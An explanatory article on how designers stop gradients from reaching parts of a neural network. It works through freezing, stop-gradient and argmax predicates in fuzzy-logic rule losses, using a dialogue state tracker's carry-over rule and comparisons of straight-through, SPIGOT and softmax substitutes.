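# Controlling Which Parts of a Neural Network Learn: Argmax Predicates and Stopped Back-Propagation

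## What does it mean for one part of a network to learn while another stays fixed?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that use adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy network has a handful of parameters, but a large language model has billions, too many to set by hand, so a program adjusts them through training. The program runs the network on examples, computes a number called the loss, which is large when the outputs are bad, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

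By default, the procedure changes every parameter that influences the loss. Designers often want to change only some of them, most commonly when they reuse a trained network for a new purpose. *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the widely used software library PyTorch, starts with ResNet-18, an image classifier with a thousand possible labels. It replaces the last layer with a new one for ten labels and trains only that layer, keeping the earlier layers fixed.

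In that example, the border between the learning part and the fixed part runs between two layers and is easy to draw. In other cases, the border may run through the middle of a single formula, or the same parameters may be on both sides of it. Which parts of a network should a given training signal change, and what happens when designers stop it from reaching the others? Answering these questions takes a little calculus, nearly all of which can be shown with a two-parameter network.

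### Gradients and the chain rule

Suppose one parameter goes up by a tiny amount while all the others stay put. The loss changes a little too, and the ratio of the two changes is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. As Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, explain, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the opposite way:

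new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

This procedure is called gradient descent. Methods that use slopes scale to billions of parameters, whereas Blondel and Roulet estimate that methods that only evaluate the loss can handle perhaps ten. Part of the reason is that computing the entire gradient takes roughly as much work as computing the loss.

Now take a network with one input, x, and two parameters, a and b. It multiplies twice:

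h = a × x, then y = b × h

The loss is (y − t)², the squared distance from y to a target t. Let x = 2, a = 1, b = 3 and t = 5. Then h is 2, y is 6 and the loss is 1.

The computation graph is the record of these operations: which values went into each one and what came out. PyTorch builds this record while the network runs. Back-propagation then works through it from the loss towards the parameters, using the chain rule, by which the slope across a sequence of operations is the product of the slopes of the individual operations. In the example it goes like this:

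- The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (y − t) = 2.
- For b, multiply by h, because y = b × h. The slope is 2 × 2 = 4.
- For h, multiply by b. The slope is 2 × 3 = 6.
- For a, carry on from h and multiply by x. The slope is 6 × 2 = 12.

As a check, raising a from 1 to 1.01 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.124, an increase close to 12 times the change in a.

With a step size of 0.01, one update gives a = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 and b = 3 − 0.04 = 2.96. The output becomes about 5.21 and the loss drops from 1 to about 0.04. A step size of 0.1 would have raised the loss to about 36, because a slope describes the loss only near the current parameters.

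How much one part of a network learns also depends on the current state of the parts between it and the loss. The slope for a contains b as a factor, so if b had been 0, the slope for a would also have been 0, and a would have learned nothing from this example, even though nobody had blocked back-propagation.

### A parameter changes by the sum over its paths

In the network above, exactly one path leads from the loss back to a. Real networks reuse their values all the time (a recurrent network, for instance, applies the same parameters at every step of a sentence), and then several paths lead to the same parameter. To see what happens, let a appear a second time:

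y = b × h + a

With x, a and b unchanged and the target set to 6, the output is now 7, so the loss is again 1 and its slope with respect to y is again 2. The parameter a receives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 through h, as before, and 2 × 1 = 2 through the new direct link, so the slope for a is the total, 14.

Blondel and Roulet justify adding the slopes by treating a value that several operations use as several identical copies, each of which feeds one operation. Each copy then has a single path and a single slope, and because the copies must all change together, their slopes add up. Slopes also add when a designer adds a second loss to the first, because the new term contributes new paths, and each parameter changes according to the sum.

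This is why the phrase "the part that learns" is imprecise. Training changes parameters, and gradients can reach a single parameter along many paths.

### Operation, path, parameter

A designer can intervene in three places, and the small network with its two routes to a is enough to tell them apart.

One way to block learning along a path is to replace a smooth step with one whose output is flat except at sudden jumps, such as rounding. In *Higher-order derivatives*, a guide to JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, rounding 3.2 gives 3.0 with a slope of 0.0. Back-propagation multiplies the slopes along a path, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

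`y = b * round(a * x) + a`

Learning can also be blocked along the path that gradients take back through the network. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but sends no gradient back. In JAX's example, the square of 3 is 9 with or without a stop-gradient, but the computed slope is 6 without one and 0 with one.

`y = b * stop_gradient(a * x) + a`

The last is the parameter. Freezing a parameter excludes it from all updates, no matter which paths lead to it. PyTorch has a switch for this on each parameter, and the ResNet-18 example uses it on all the old layers.

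`a.requires_grad = False`

With the same numbers as before, the gradients come out as follows.

| Intervention | Slope used to update a | Slope used to update b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 |
| Round a × x | 2 | 4 |
| Stop-gradient on a × x | 2 | 4 |
| Freeze a | 0 | 4 |
| Freeze b | 14 | 0 |

Rounding and stop-gradient both remove the 12 that came through h but leave the 2 that comes through the direct link, so a still moves. A stop-gradient on the route through h is therefore not enough to keep a fixed. Only freezing brings its slope to zero here.

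Rounding and stop-gradient have the same effect on the gradients but not on the network's output. After one update with a step size of 0.01, a is 0.98 and a × x is 1.96. The network then multiplies b by 1.96 if it uses stop-gradient and by 2 if it uses rounding. The choice of operation therefore affects both what the network computes and what it learns.

Operations like rounding have a slope of zero everywhere except at their jumps, so the usual term "non-differentiable" is a little loose. Blondel and Roulet note that the derivatives of a hard threshold, a function that returns 0 below some value and 1 above it, are well defined nearly everywhere but uninformative.

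The last row of the table is easy to get wrong. Freezing b holds it at 3, but gradients still flow through the multiplication by b, so a receives its full gradient of 14. A frozen component therefore still passes gradients to earlier components. This doesn't matter in the ResNet-18 example, where the frozen layers come first and the only learning layer is at the end, but it would if someone put a new trainable layer in front of the frozen ones.

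One reason to block a gradient path instead of freezing a component is that different losses may train different parameters, as JAX's guide mentions. A designer may want one loss to train a component without another loss changing it. Freezing the component would stop both losses from training it.

### Turning a rule into a loss

So far the loss has measured the distance between an output and a target, but it can also measure how badly a network breaks a rule. Altszyler, Brusco and colleagues did this for a dialogue system in *Zero-shot Multi-Domain Dialog State Tracking Using Descriptive Rules* (2020). The rest of the subject depends on their construction, so it is worth describing in full.

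Ordinary logic has only two truth values, true and false. Gradient descent can't learn from a quantity that jumps between two values, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, as with rounding. A predicate is therefore a function that returns how true a statement is, from 0 for false to 1 for true. The simplest predicates use a probability that the network already outputs. If an image classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "this picture contains a beak", then 0.9 can serve as the truth value of that statement.

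Predicates combine through formulas that agree with ordinary logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1 and fill in the range between:

- not X = 1 − X
- X and Y = XY
- X or Y = X + Y − XY
- if X then Y = 1 − X(1 − Y)

The last formula follows from the first two. An if-then statement is false only when its condition X holds and its consequent Y does not, so it means the same as "not (X and not Y)". Replacing "not Y" with 1 − Y, "and" with a product, and the outer "not" with subtraction from 1 gives 1 − X(1 − Y).

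The rule "if the picture contains a beak, then it contains a bird" has a truth of 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28 when the network gives 0.9 for the beak and 0.2 for the bird. Altszyler and colleagues define the loss of a rule as 1 minus its truth, here 0.72. They add up the losses of all the rules, multiply the total by a weight that sets how much the rules count, and add the result to the network's ordinary loss. The rules add paths to the graph but no new parameters, and the gradients from these paths are added to the sum at each parameter.

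Blondel and Roulet explain these formulas in terms of probability. If two events are independent, XY is the probability that both happen, and X + Y − XY is the probability that at least one does. The formulas can give the wrong result when the events are not independent. For example, "if X then X" is always true, but the formula returns 0.75 when X is 0.5. A rule whose two sides overlap in meaning will therefore penalize the network even when there is nothing to correct.

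Blondel and Roulet list formulas for "and" besides the product that also agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1. They include the minimum of X and Y, and the Łukasiewicz version, which is the larger of X + Y − 1 and 0. The choice of formula affects which parts of the network learn, perhaps without the designer meaning it to. With X = 0.9 and Y = 0.2, the product has a slope of 0.2 with respect to X and 0.9 with respect to Y, so both receive a signal, but Y's is stronger. The minimum depends only on Y at that point, so X receives nothing. The Łukasiewicz version has a slope of 1 for each, so both receive an equal signal.

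With the product, the gradient of the beak rule reaches both of its sides. The loss of 0.72 shrinks if the network raises its probability for "bird", which is the intended effect, but also if it lowers its probability for "beak".

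## Why might one side of an if-then rule need to be kept from learning?

The loss for a rule "if X then Y" is X(1 − Y), and it affects how far gradient descent raises "bird" and lowers "beak".

### The two slopes

Raise X by a tiny amount while Y stays put, and the loss goes up by 1 − Y times that amount. Raise Y instead, and the loss goes down by X times that amount. So:

- slope for the condition = 1 − Y
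- slope for the consequent = −X

Training therefore lowers X and raises Y. How hard it pushes each side depends on the value of the other side.

| Picture | X (beak) | Y (bird) | Loss | Slope for X | Slope for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fails outright | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Earlier example | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Probably neither | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| Probably both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

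When the rule fails outright, training pushes the condition down exactly as strongly as it pushes the consequent up. More surprisingly, a picture with neither a beak nor a bird (third row) pushes the condition down almost as strongly, even though it provides no information about the rule and its loss is small.

If training could adjust the beak probability X and the bird probability Y directly, in very small steps, X would fall at the rate 1 − Y while 1 − Y fell at the rate X. The quantity X² − (1 − Y)² would then stay constant, which determines where training ends. If X starts at 0.9 and Y at 0.2, Y reaches 1 when X has dropped to about 0.41, so the beak probability falls by more than half even though the beak is plainly in the picture. If X starts at 0.5 and Y at 0.2, X reaches 0 first. The loss is then zero, and learning stops with Y at only 0.38.

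van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, give a similar example for the rule "all ravens are black", in which a network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" can end at 0.3 and 1. They list four ways to read a prediction of a raven that isn't black. The object may be a black raven, or something that is neither black nor a raven. Both predictions may be wrong, which would make it a black object of some other kind. Or it may be a real exception to the rule. The loss contains no information about which reading is correct. When the two pushes are equal, training heads for the reading on which both predictions are wrong, and van Krieken and colleagues consider that one more or less useless.

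These slopes come from one particular formula for "if", 1 − X(1 − Y), which the dialogue paper misnames. Altszyler and colleagues call it the residuum of the product, but it is the Reichenbach implication, which reads "if X then Y" as "not X, or Y". The residuum of the product is the Goguen implication, which equals 1 when X is at most Y and Y/X otherwise. At X = 1 and Y = 0, the Goguen formula has a slope of 0 for the condition, so a complete failure of the rule would train only the consequent. The error doesn't affect the paper's derivation, because its formulas and slopes are all consistent with Reichenbach, but a programmer who implemented the named formula would get different gradients. The "not X, or Y" reading is still used, for example in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026).

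### Obeying a rule by denying its condition

In ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is vacuously true, meaning it is true whatever the consequent is. This is harmless in a proof, but in training it lets a network satisfy the beak rule on every picture by never reporting a beak.

He, Dai and Li (2022) call this tendency implication bias in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* and show it in a small example that uses the Reichenbach formula. Their data are colored shapes in which every blue object is a circle and every circle is blue. They gave the network only shape labels and one rule, either "if blue then circle" or "if circle then blue". The network predicted the colors correctly at first, but after training with either rule it no longer called anything blue. He and colleagues attribute this to the objects that are neither blue nor circular.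 Each adds only a small loss, as in the third row of the table, but these objects are the majority, and training on them lowers the predicted truth value of the condition.

In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Differentiable Reasoning* (2019), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen found that the average gradient on the conditions of their rules was about 100 times the average gradient on the consequents. They were training a network to identify objects and their parts in photographs, using rules and only seven labeled pictures. They took the logarithm of each rule's truth, which changes the gradients somewhat.

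Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, removed the labels of all the sixes from a standard set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6. A network trained without the rule recognized no sixes, and for 27.4% of them it denied that the rotated image was a 9. After training with DL2, an existing method for turning rules into losses, it denied the condition for 91.3% of the sixes and still recognized none. Because denying the condition satisfies the rule, the network obeyed the rule far more often without getting any better at recognizing sixes.

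Li and colleagues also tested four other existing methods, and none taught the network to recognize any sixes. Their own method, which learns a separate weight for each side of the rule, reached 97.7%, but that result may be fragile. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran the method on the same task with their own training setup, and the network recognized no sixes and denied the condition 96.9% of the time. With another method, Semantic Loss, it denied the condition every time. Denial is common but not inevitable, since two systems did learn the digit, DeepStochLog at 97.7% and Takemura and Inoue's own at 92.3%.

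### A condition made of the network's own earlier output

Altszyler and colleagues faced this problem in a dialogue state tracker, the part of a booking assistant that records what the user wants. Each entry in the record has a domain, a slot and a value, such as "restaurant, area, north". After every turn of the conversation, the tracker outputs a probability for each possible value of each slot.

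They built on the tracker that Ramadan, Budzianowski and Gašić (2018) describe in *Large-Scale Multi-Domain Belief Tracking with Knowledge Sharing*. It compares the words of the conversation with the names of the slots and values using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. All slots share the same parameters, so the tracker can give a probability to a value that never appeared among its training labels. A recurrent component carries the probabilities from one turn to the next, and gradients can flow back through it to earlier turns.

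The training data came from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people, which Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) present in *MultiWOZ*. It covers 27 slots in five domains. Altszyler and colleagues deleted every price-range label from the training set, as if a client had asked for a new slot after the data collection was over. In place of the labels they wrote twelve rules, two for each combination of a domain (hotel or restaurant) with a price (cheap, moderate or expensive). For expensive hotels, the two rules are:

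- Keyword rule (R1 in the paper): if the user's message contains a word like "expensive" and a word like "hotel", then the tracker should predict an expensive hotel.
- Carry-over rule (R2): if the tracker's previous prediction was an expensive hotel, and the user has not said a word like "moderate" or "cheap", then its next prediction should also be an expensive hotel.

The condition of the keyword rule checks whether the message contains a word similar enough to "expensive" and a word similar enough to "hotel". As long as the word embeddings stay fixed, training cannot change the result, so the condition does not need to be kept from learning.

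The carry-over rule is different because its condition contains the tracker's own prediction from the previous turn. Suppose a user asks for an expensive hotel and in the next message adds that the stay is for two nights. The tracker gives "expensive" a probability of 0.9 after the first message and 0.2 after the second. No other price has come up, so X is 0.9 and Y is 0.2, as in the beak example. The right correction is to raise the 0.2, but the rule also lowers the 0.9, which was correct.

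This also interferes with the keyword rule. The first prediction is the consequent of that rule, whose condition is fully true here, so the slope from the keyword rule is −1. The carry-over rule adds a slope of 0.8, making the total −0.2 (ignoring what flows through the recurrent component). The carry-over rule should preserve the prediction, but it cancels four fifths of the signal that trains the tracker to make it.

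Altszyler and colleagues conclude that a rule of this type should train only its "then" side. They explain that they don't want the network to learn how to make the condition true. By their own slopes the danger runs the other way, since training makes the condition false, but the remedy is the same in either case. They offer two:

- Compute the predicate with a function such as argmax, the operation that picks the largest of several values and discards how large it was. The condition then asks only whether "expensive" had the highest probability at the previous turn, and its slope is zero, as with rounding.
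- Stop back-propagation in the chosen subterm, the part of the rule's expression that holds the previous prediction, by means of a stop-gradient.

They describe the protected side as "frozen", but in the previous section's terms, both remedies block a path without freezing any parameters. The tracker uses the same parameters at every turn, so the update that raises the second prediction may also change how the tracker would handle the first message.

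A rule whose condition is blocked from learning works much like a label. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) writes an ordinary labeled example as a rule whose condition is the constant "true". With X fixed at 1, the loss is 1 − Y, and only the prediction can change. A carry-over rule with a blocked condition treats the previous prediction as a label for the next one, weighted by its truth value. That label is only as accurate as the previous prediction. Altszyler and colleagues trained their trackers from scratch, so the keyword rules had to produce a good prediction before there was one to carry over.

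### How well the twelve rules worked

Altszyler and colleagues trained the tracker with four different values of the rules' weight, w, and ran each setting three times. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the tracker's predictions that are right with the share of the true values it finds. For comparison, they trained a tracker with no rules and no price-range slot. Their text and the caption of their results chart differ about the other slots, so the table includes both versions.

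| Rule weight w | Mean F1, price range | Mean F1, other slots (caption) | Other slots compared with no rules (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | no such slot | 0.817 | |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.823 | 0.7% lower |
| 30 | 0.493 | 0.697 | no significant difference |
| 100 | 0.521 | 0.832 | notable decrease (p = 0.06) |
| 300 | 0.436 | 0.581 | 29% lower (p = 0.004) |

The tracker learned something about prices without any price labels. At w = 10 the rules had little effect, at 30 and 100 the price-range score was around 0.5, and at 300 it fell again while scores for the other slots dropped sharply. A score of 0.5 is well below the F1 of about 0.88 that Ramadan and colleagues reported over all slots together when training with all the labels. No price-range score is given for a tracker without rules, so we can't tell how much of the 0.5 came from the rules and how much the tracker might have got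 from its word embeddings alone.

The harm to the other slots is harder to judge. Altszyler and colleagues recommend w = 30 as the best compromise because it taught the new slot without significant harm to the others. According to the caption, however, w = 30 cut the score on the other slots from 0.817 to 0.697, while w = 100 raised it slightly. The figures for 30 and 100 are probably swapped in the caption, since switching them back would make both agree with the text. If the caption is right, w = 100 was better than w = 30 for both the new slot and the others, and the recommendation is mistaken. The figures for w = 10 also conflict, since 0.823 is a rise of 0.7%, not a fall, but the difference is too small to be meaningful here. The six runs without rules had a spread of 0.085 around their mean. With so much variation and only three runs per weight, a real loss of several points could easily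 fail to reach significance.

None of this is evidence about blocking, because Altszyler and colleagues don't report whether they used either of their two remedies in these runs. They also didn't compare argmax with stopped back-propagation, or either one with a tracker in which both sides of the carry-over rule could learn. The reasons for protecting the condition come from the slopes and from what other researchers have seen networks do with unprotected rules.

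The practical need for such rules has shrunk since 2020, because general language models can track a dialogue without training on the task. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) cites a test on a later version of MultiWOZ in which ChatGPT scored 31.5% on joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right.

### When the consequent is the side to protect

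The carry-over rule has a trustworthy condition and a doubtful consequent, but in other rules the condition is the doubtful side. Suppose the rule is "if it is a raven, then it is black", and a well-tested program judges color while a new, unreliable one identifies birds. For a photograph of a seagull, the new program gives "raven" a probability of 0.8 and the tested one gives "black" a probability of 0.05. The slopes are 0.95 for the condition and −0.8 for the consequent, so training both programs would correctly lower "raven" but would also raise "black", teaching the reliable program to call white birds black. The designer should therefore block the consequent and let the condition learn.

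Inferring that something is not a raven because it is not black is called modus tollens. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that this is usually the right correction for such a rule, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than ravens. For the same reason, the updates in their photograph experiment that lowered a condition's truth value were nearly always correct.

A dialogue tracker could also use a rule of this kind, such as "if the tracker predicts an expensive hotel, then the user has at some point said a word like 'expensive'". Training can't change what the user said. If the rule fails, the conversation doesn't support the prediction, so the designer wants training to lower the prediction's probability.

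## What happens to learning when a predicate is computed with argmax?

Suppose that, in the carry-over rule, the tracker's previous prediction gave "expensive" 0.45, "moderate" 0.40 and "cheap" 0.15. Programs often write the output of argmax as a list with a 1 for the highest-scoring option and a 0 for the others, here (1, 0, 0). The truth value of the condition "the previous prediction was an expensive hotel" is the first number in that list, which is 1.

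Now move a little probability from "expensive" to "moderate" and watch the condition.

| Probability moved | Expensive, moderate, cheap | Argmax output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.15 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.025 | 0.425, 0.425, 0.15 | tie | undecided |
| 0.03 | 0.42, 0.43, 0.15 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

Away from the tie, a small step doesn't change the output, so the slope is 0. At the tie, the output changes by 1 however small the step. Dividing that 1 by a step of 0.01 gives 100 and by a step of 0.001 gives 1,000, so the ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. Peng, Thomson and Smith (2018), in *Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT*, describe argmax as piecewise constant, with a gradient that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. Exact ties are rare in a real network, and when one occurs the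 software picks one of the tied values.

Suppose the tracker's next prediction gives "expensive" 0.2. The rule's loss is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and its slope with respect to the condition is also 0.8, as it would be for any condition. Back-propagation then multiplies this slope by the slope of argmax, which is 0, so no gradient reaches the previous prediction along this path. The consequent still receives its slope of −1, so the rule trains only its "then" side.

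In PyTorch the path is actually missing, because argmax returns an integer position and the library doesn't track gradients for integers. The effect on training is the same, except that if a loss depends on the parameters only through argmax, PyTorch raises an error instead of silently failing to train them.

### What the forward pass loses

Argmax blocks the gradient by changing the value, here from 0.45 to 1. The consequent's slope is −X, where X is the truth value of the condition, so X also sets how strongly the rule pushes the next prediction upward. The table compares that push when the condition uses the probability itself and when it uses argmax.

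| Previous prediction (expensive, moderate, cheap) | Push with the probability | Push with argmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

With argmax, a tracker that gives "expensive" a probability near 1 produces the same training signal as one that rates it only slightly above the other prices. The middle two predictions are almost identical, yet the rule for expensive hotels applies at full strength to one and not at all to the other. This matters most early in training, when a tracker's probabilities are all close to a third and chance mostly determines which is highest. The rule then trains the next prediction to repeat that chance result. If the predicate used probabilities instead, the rules for the three prices would have about equal influence.

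The last row shows an advantage of argmax, which is that it removes the small upward push "expensive" would get from a condition that uses the probability. That push occurs on every message where the tracker assigns "expensive" a little probability, and it adds up over thousands of messages.

Argmax can't express a graded rule such as "the surer the tracker was, the more its prediction should persist". A designer who worries about near-ties can replace argmax with a test such as "is the probability above 0.8?". This test is just as flat, so it blocks learning just as well, though its output still jumps at 0.8. A cutoff can also be too high for every condition. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, a threshold of 0.5 would make all three conditions false. If the designer wants to keep the 0.45 itself, a stop-gradient can preserve it while blocking learning.

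### Min and max keep the value but choose who learns

Argmax is easy to confuse with max, which behaves quite differently in training. For the same three prices, max returns 0.45, and if "expensive" rises to 0.46, the output also rises to 0.46. The slope of max is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others, so a programmer who writes max instead of argmax does not block back-propagation through the largest value.

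Max and its counterpart min are the "or" and "and" of Gödel logic, one of the systems that extend ordinary logic to intermediate truth values. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, work out where gradients go in such formulas. They let truth values be any real number, positive for true and negative for false, so that "not" just flips the sign. Every operation then has a slope of −1, 0 or 1, and they prove that exactly one path from the formula down to a basic statement has a slope other than zero. (At a tie, they assume that the software selects one branch.)

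The paper's example is the formula "(A or B) and not B". If A is 0.5 and B is 0.3, then "A or B" is 0.5, "not B" is −0.3, and the whole formula takes the smaller value, −0.3. Only B affects the result, with a slope of −1, so training lowers B and does not change A. If B were −0.6, "not B" would be 0.6, the formula would take its value of 0.5 from A, and training would change only A.

On the scale from 0 to 1, "if X then Y" becomes the larger of 1 − X and Y. With the beak at 0.9 and the bird at 0.2, that is the larger of 0.1 and 0.2, so only "bird" learns, which is what the designer wants. But if the classifier had given the beak 0.6, the two numbers would be 0.4 and 0.2, so only "beak" would learn, and training would lower its value. Max keeps one side of the rule from learning at each step, but which side depends on the current values and can change from one picture to the next.

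Daniele and van Krieken show that training on a set of such rules amounts to a discrete search in which each step works on one statement in one broken rule. Like other searches of this kind, it can get stuck where no single change helps, so they add random noise to help it escape.

### Using the zero slope as a switch

In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) deliberately include a flat function in their losses, an indicator that returns 1 if a test succeeds and 0 if it fails. They multiply it by a trainable factor and explain that the indicator acts as a constant in the product.

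Their method first rounds each of the network's probabilities to 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. It writes each rule as a list of alternatives, so "if a then b" becomes "not a, or b". For each rule, it subtracts the truth value of each alternative from 1 and multiplies the results to get a number U. U is 1 if every alternative is false, meaning the network has broken the rule, and 0 otherwise. For "if a then b", U is a(1 − b), which is the rule loss from the previous sections computed with rounded values.

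One of their losses is the average over all rules of

I × U, where I is 1 if U = 1 and 0 otherwise.

By the product rule of calculus, its slope has two terms:

slope of (I × U) = (slope of I) × U + I × (slope of U)

The indicator I is flat, so the first term vanishes and I × (slope of U) remains. In their proof, Yang and colleagues treat the set of broken rules as fixed and differentiate only U within it, which gives the same result. For a broken rule with a = 1 and b = 0, I is 1 and the slopes are 1 for a and −1 for b. For a rule the network already obeys, I is 0, so no part of the network learns from it.

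The indicator I never changes the value of this loss. U is always 0 or 1 here, so I × U equals U. The indicator changes only the gradient. When a and b are both 1, the network satisfies the rule and U is 0, but U still has a slope of −1 with respect to b. The indicator stops this slope from pushing b further upward during training.

Yang and colleagues also do the reverse, using a loss that is always 0 but has a gradient. For each alternative in a rule that the network obeys, they add 1 − T if its truth T is 1, and T if its truth is 0. Minimizing this loss pushes T further towards its current value, which makes the network more confident in predictions that already satisfy the rules.

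They give an example with two rules, "if a and b then c" and "if a then b", in which a is a known fact and the network gives b a probability of 0.1 and c a probability of 0.9. They add the losses above to another loss for rules whose conditions are all known facts. The slopes of the total loss are 0 for a, −1 for b and −0.5 for c, so b rises sharply and c rises a little. a doesn't move because the method replaces the network's output for a known fact with a constant.

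The indicator in these losses selects which rules train the network. It doesn't protect the condition of a broken rule, since both a and b learn unless one of them is a known fact. For the carry-over rule, the test has to be about the condition itself:

loss = (1 if "expensive" won the previous turn, otherwise 0) × (1 − Y)

This is the argmax condition again, and by the same calculation only Y learns.

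The method rounds every probability before computing U. Rounding is as flat as the indicator, so without a substitute gradient every slope would be zero and the network would learn nothing. Yang and colleagues give the rounding step a substitute gradient but leave the indicators without one.

### The straight-through estimator

The substitute that they use, the straight-through estimator, keeps the hard value in the forward pass and uses the slope of some smoother function in the backward pass. A single line of code is enough:

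`hard + soft - stop_gradient(soft)`

For the carry-over condition, the hard value is 1 and the soft value is 0.45. The forward pass gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 1, as before. In the backward pass, the hard value contributes nothing because argmax is flat, and neither does the stopped copy because of the stop-gradient. The soft value in the middle has a slope of 1, so the condition's slope of 0.8 reaches it unchanged, and training lowers the previous prediction as if there were no argmax.

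The loss that the network computes has a gradient of zero, so the straight-through estimator's result is not the gradient of that loss. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding a very fine sawtooth to a step function, with teeth that rise at a slope of 1 and then drop straight back. If the teeth are small enough, the sum is practically the same as the step function, yet its slope is 1 wherever the slope is defined. The estimator follows the rising edges and ignores the drops, so its update may leave the loss unchanged or even raise it.

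How well this works depends on the substitute. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a network learned to read handwritten digits from labels that indicated only whether a given digit appeared in a set of five images. Rounding the network's raw scores and passing the gradient back unchanged gave an accuracy of 51.1%, with a spread of about 25 points between runs. Cutting off the gradient for scores outside the range −1 to 1 raised the accuracy to 88.0%. Converting the scores to probabilities before rounding, again with an unchanged gradient, raised it to 95.0%, with a spread of half a point. Yang and colleagues attribute this last gain to rounding losing less information, because a probability is closer to its rounded value than a raw score is.

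### Projections, softer choices and random draws

Plain straight-through estimation ignores any constraints on the choice. In the example, it pushes the probability of "expensive" down without accounting for the need to move that probability to other options. The constraints can be much stricter when the choice is a structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar in which every word depends on exactly one other. Peng and colleagues designed SPIGOT (structured projection of intermediate gradients optimization technique) for such cases.

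SPIGOT first treats the hard choice as if it could be adjusted directly. The choice is (1, 0, 0) and the slopes arriving from the rule are (0.8, 0, 0), so a step of size 1 leads to (0.2, 0, 0). These numbers don't add up to 1, so SPIGOT moves to the nearest point whose numbers do and aren't negative, about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27). It then passes back the original choice minus this point, about (0.53, −0.27, −0.27). Training lowers the score for "expensive" and raises the other two.

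*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins, 2020) shows that the straight-through estimator and SPIGOT both train the scores towards a guessed label. The training data don't include the correct hidden choice, so each method uses the later loss to guess a better choice than the network's current one. The straight-through estimator's guess may not be a valid mixture of choices, for example (0.2, 0, 0), while SPIGOT's guess always is. Either guess may be wrong, because it comes from a single step away from the current choice.

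A relaxation, usually softmax, removes the hard choice. Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities, and the next part of the network receives a blend of the options in those proportions. The gradient is exact, but it is the gradient of a network that blends options instead of choosing one. In the carry-over rule, the condition goes back to being 0.45, and it can learn.

Lowering the temperature, a number that the scores are divided by before softmax is applied, brings softmax closer to argmax. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 to about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.00, and at 0.01 the probability of "expensive" is almost 1. The slope of the winning probability with respect to its own score rises from 0.25 at a temperature of 1 to 1.8 at 0.1, then falls to less than 0.001 at 0.01. A designer who keeps lowering the temperature to get a cleaner choice will eventually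 block learning again.

The network can also draw its choice at random according to the probabilities. The average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a useful gradient that training can estimate from the draws. This estimate is right on average but very noisy.

### How the substitutes compare

Mihaylova and colleagues tested all of these on artificial data in which the right hidden choice was known. They generated points in several clusters and gave each cluster its own rule for dividing its points into two classes. The first part of the network picked a cluster for each point without seeing any cluster labels, and the second part applied a separate linear classifier for each cluster. They measured how often the final class was right and how well the network recovered the clusters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are medians of four runs with ten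 clusters.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cluster recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One linear classifier, no clusters | 60.0 | 0 |
| True clusters given | 88.5 | 100 |
| Softmax relaxation | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| Straight-through, gradient passed unchanged | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| Straight-through, slope of softmax | 76.0 | 82.8 |
| SPIGOT | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| SPIGOT variant starting from softmax | 83.5 | 94.9 |
| Random draws | 59.8 | 55.6 |
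| Random draws with noise reduction | 84.7 | 96.8 |

Softmax was the most accurate of the methods that had to find the clusters themselves, but partly because it mixed them. The straight-through estimator was two points less accurate but recovered the clusters much better. Plain SPIGOT did badly on both measures, and taking more steps to improve its guess did not substantially help. No experiment tested an argmax with no substitute, which would have been a useful comparison. The first part would have kept its random starting choices while the second part learned to work with them, so the difference in results would have shown how much the substitutes helped.

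The ranking changes with the task. When the same researchers classified movie reviews, with a grammatical diagram as the hidden choice, SPIGOT had the highest average accuracy at 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the straight-through estimator and 84.0% for a model with no diagram. SPIGOT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs, so this order is uncertain.

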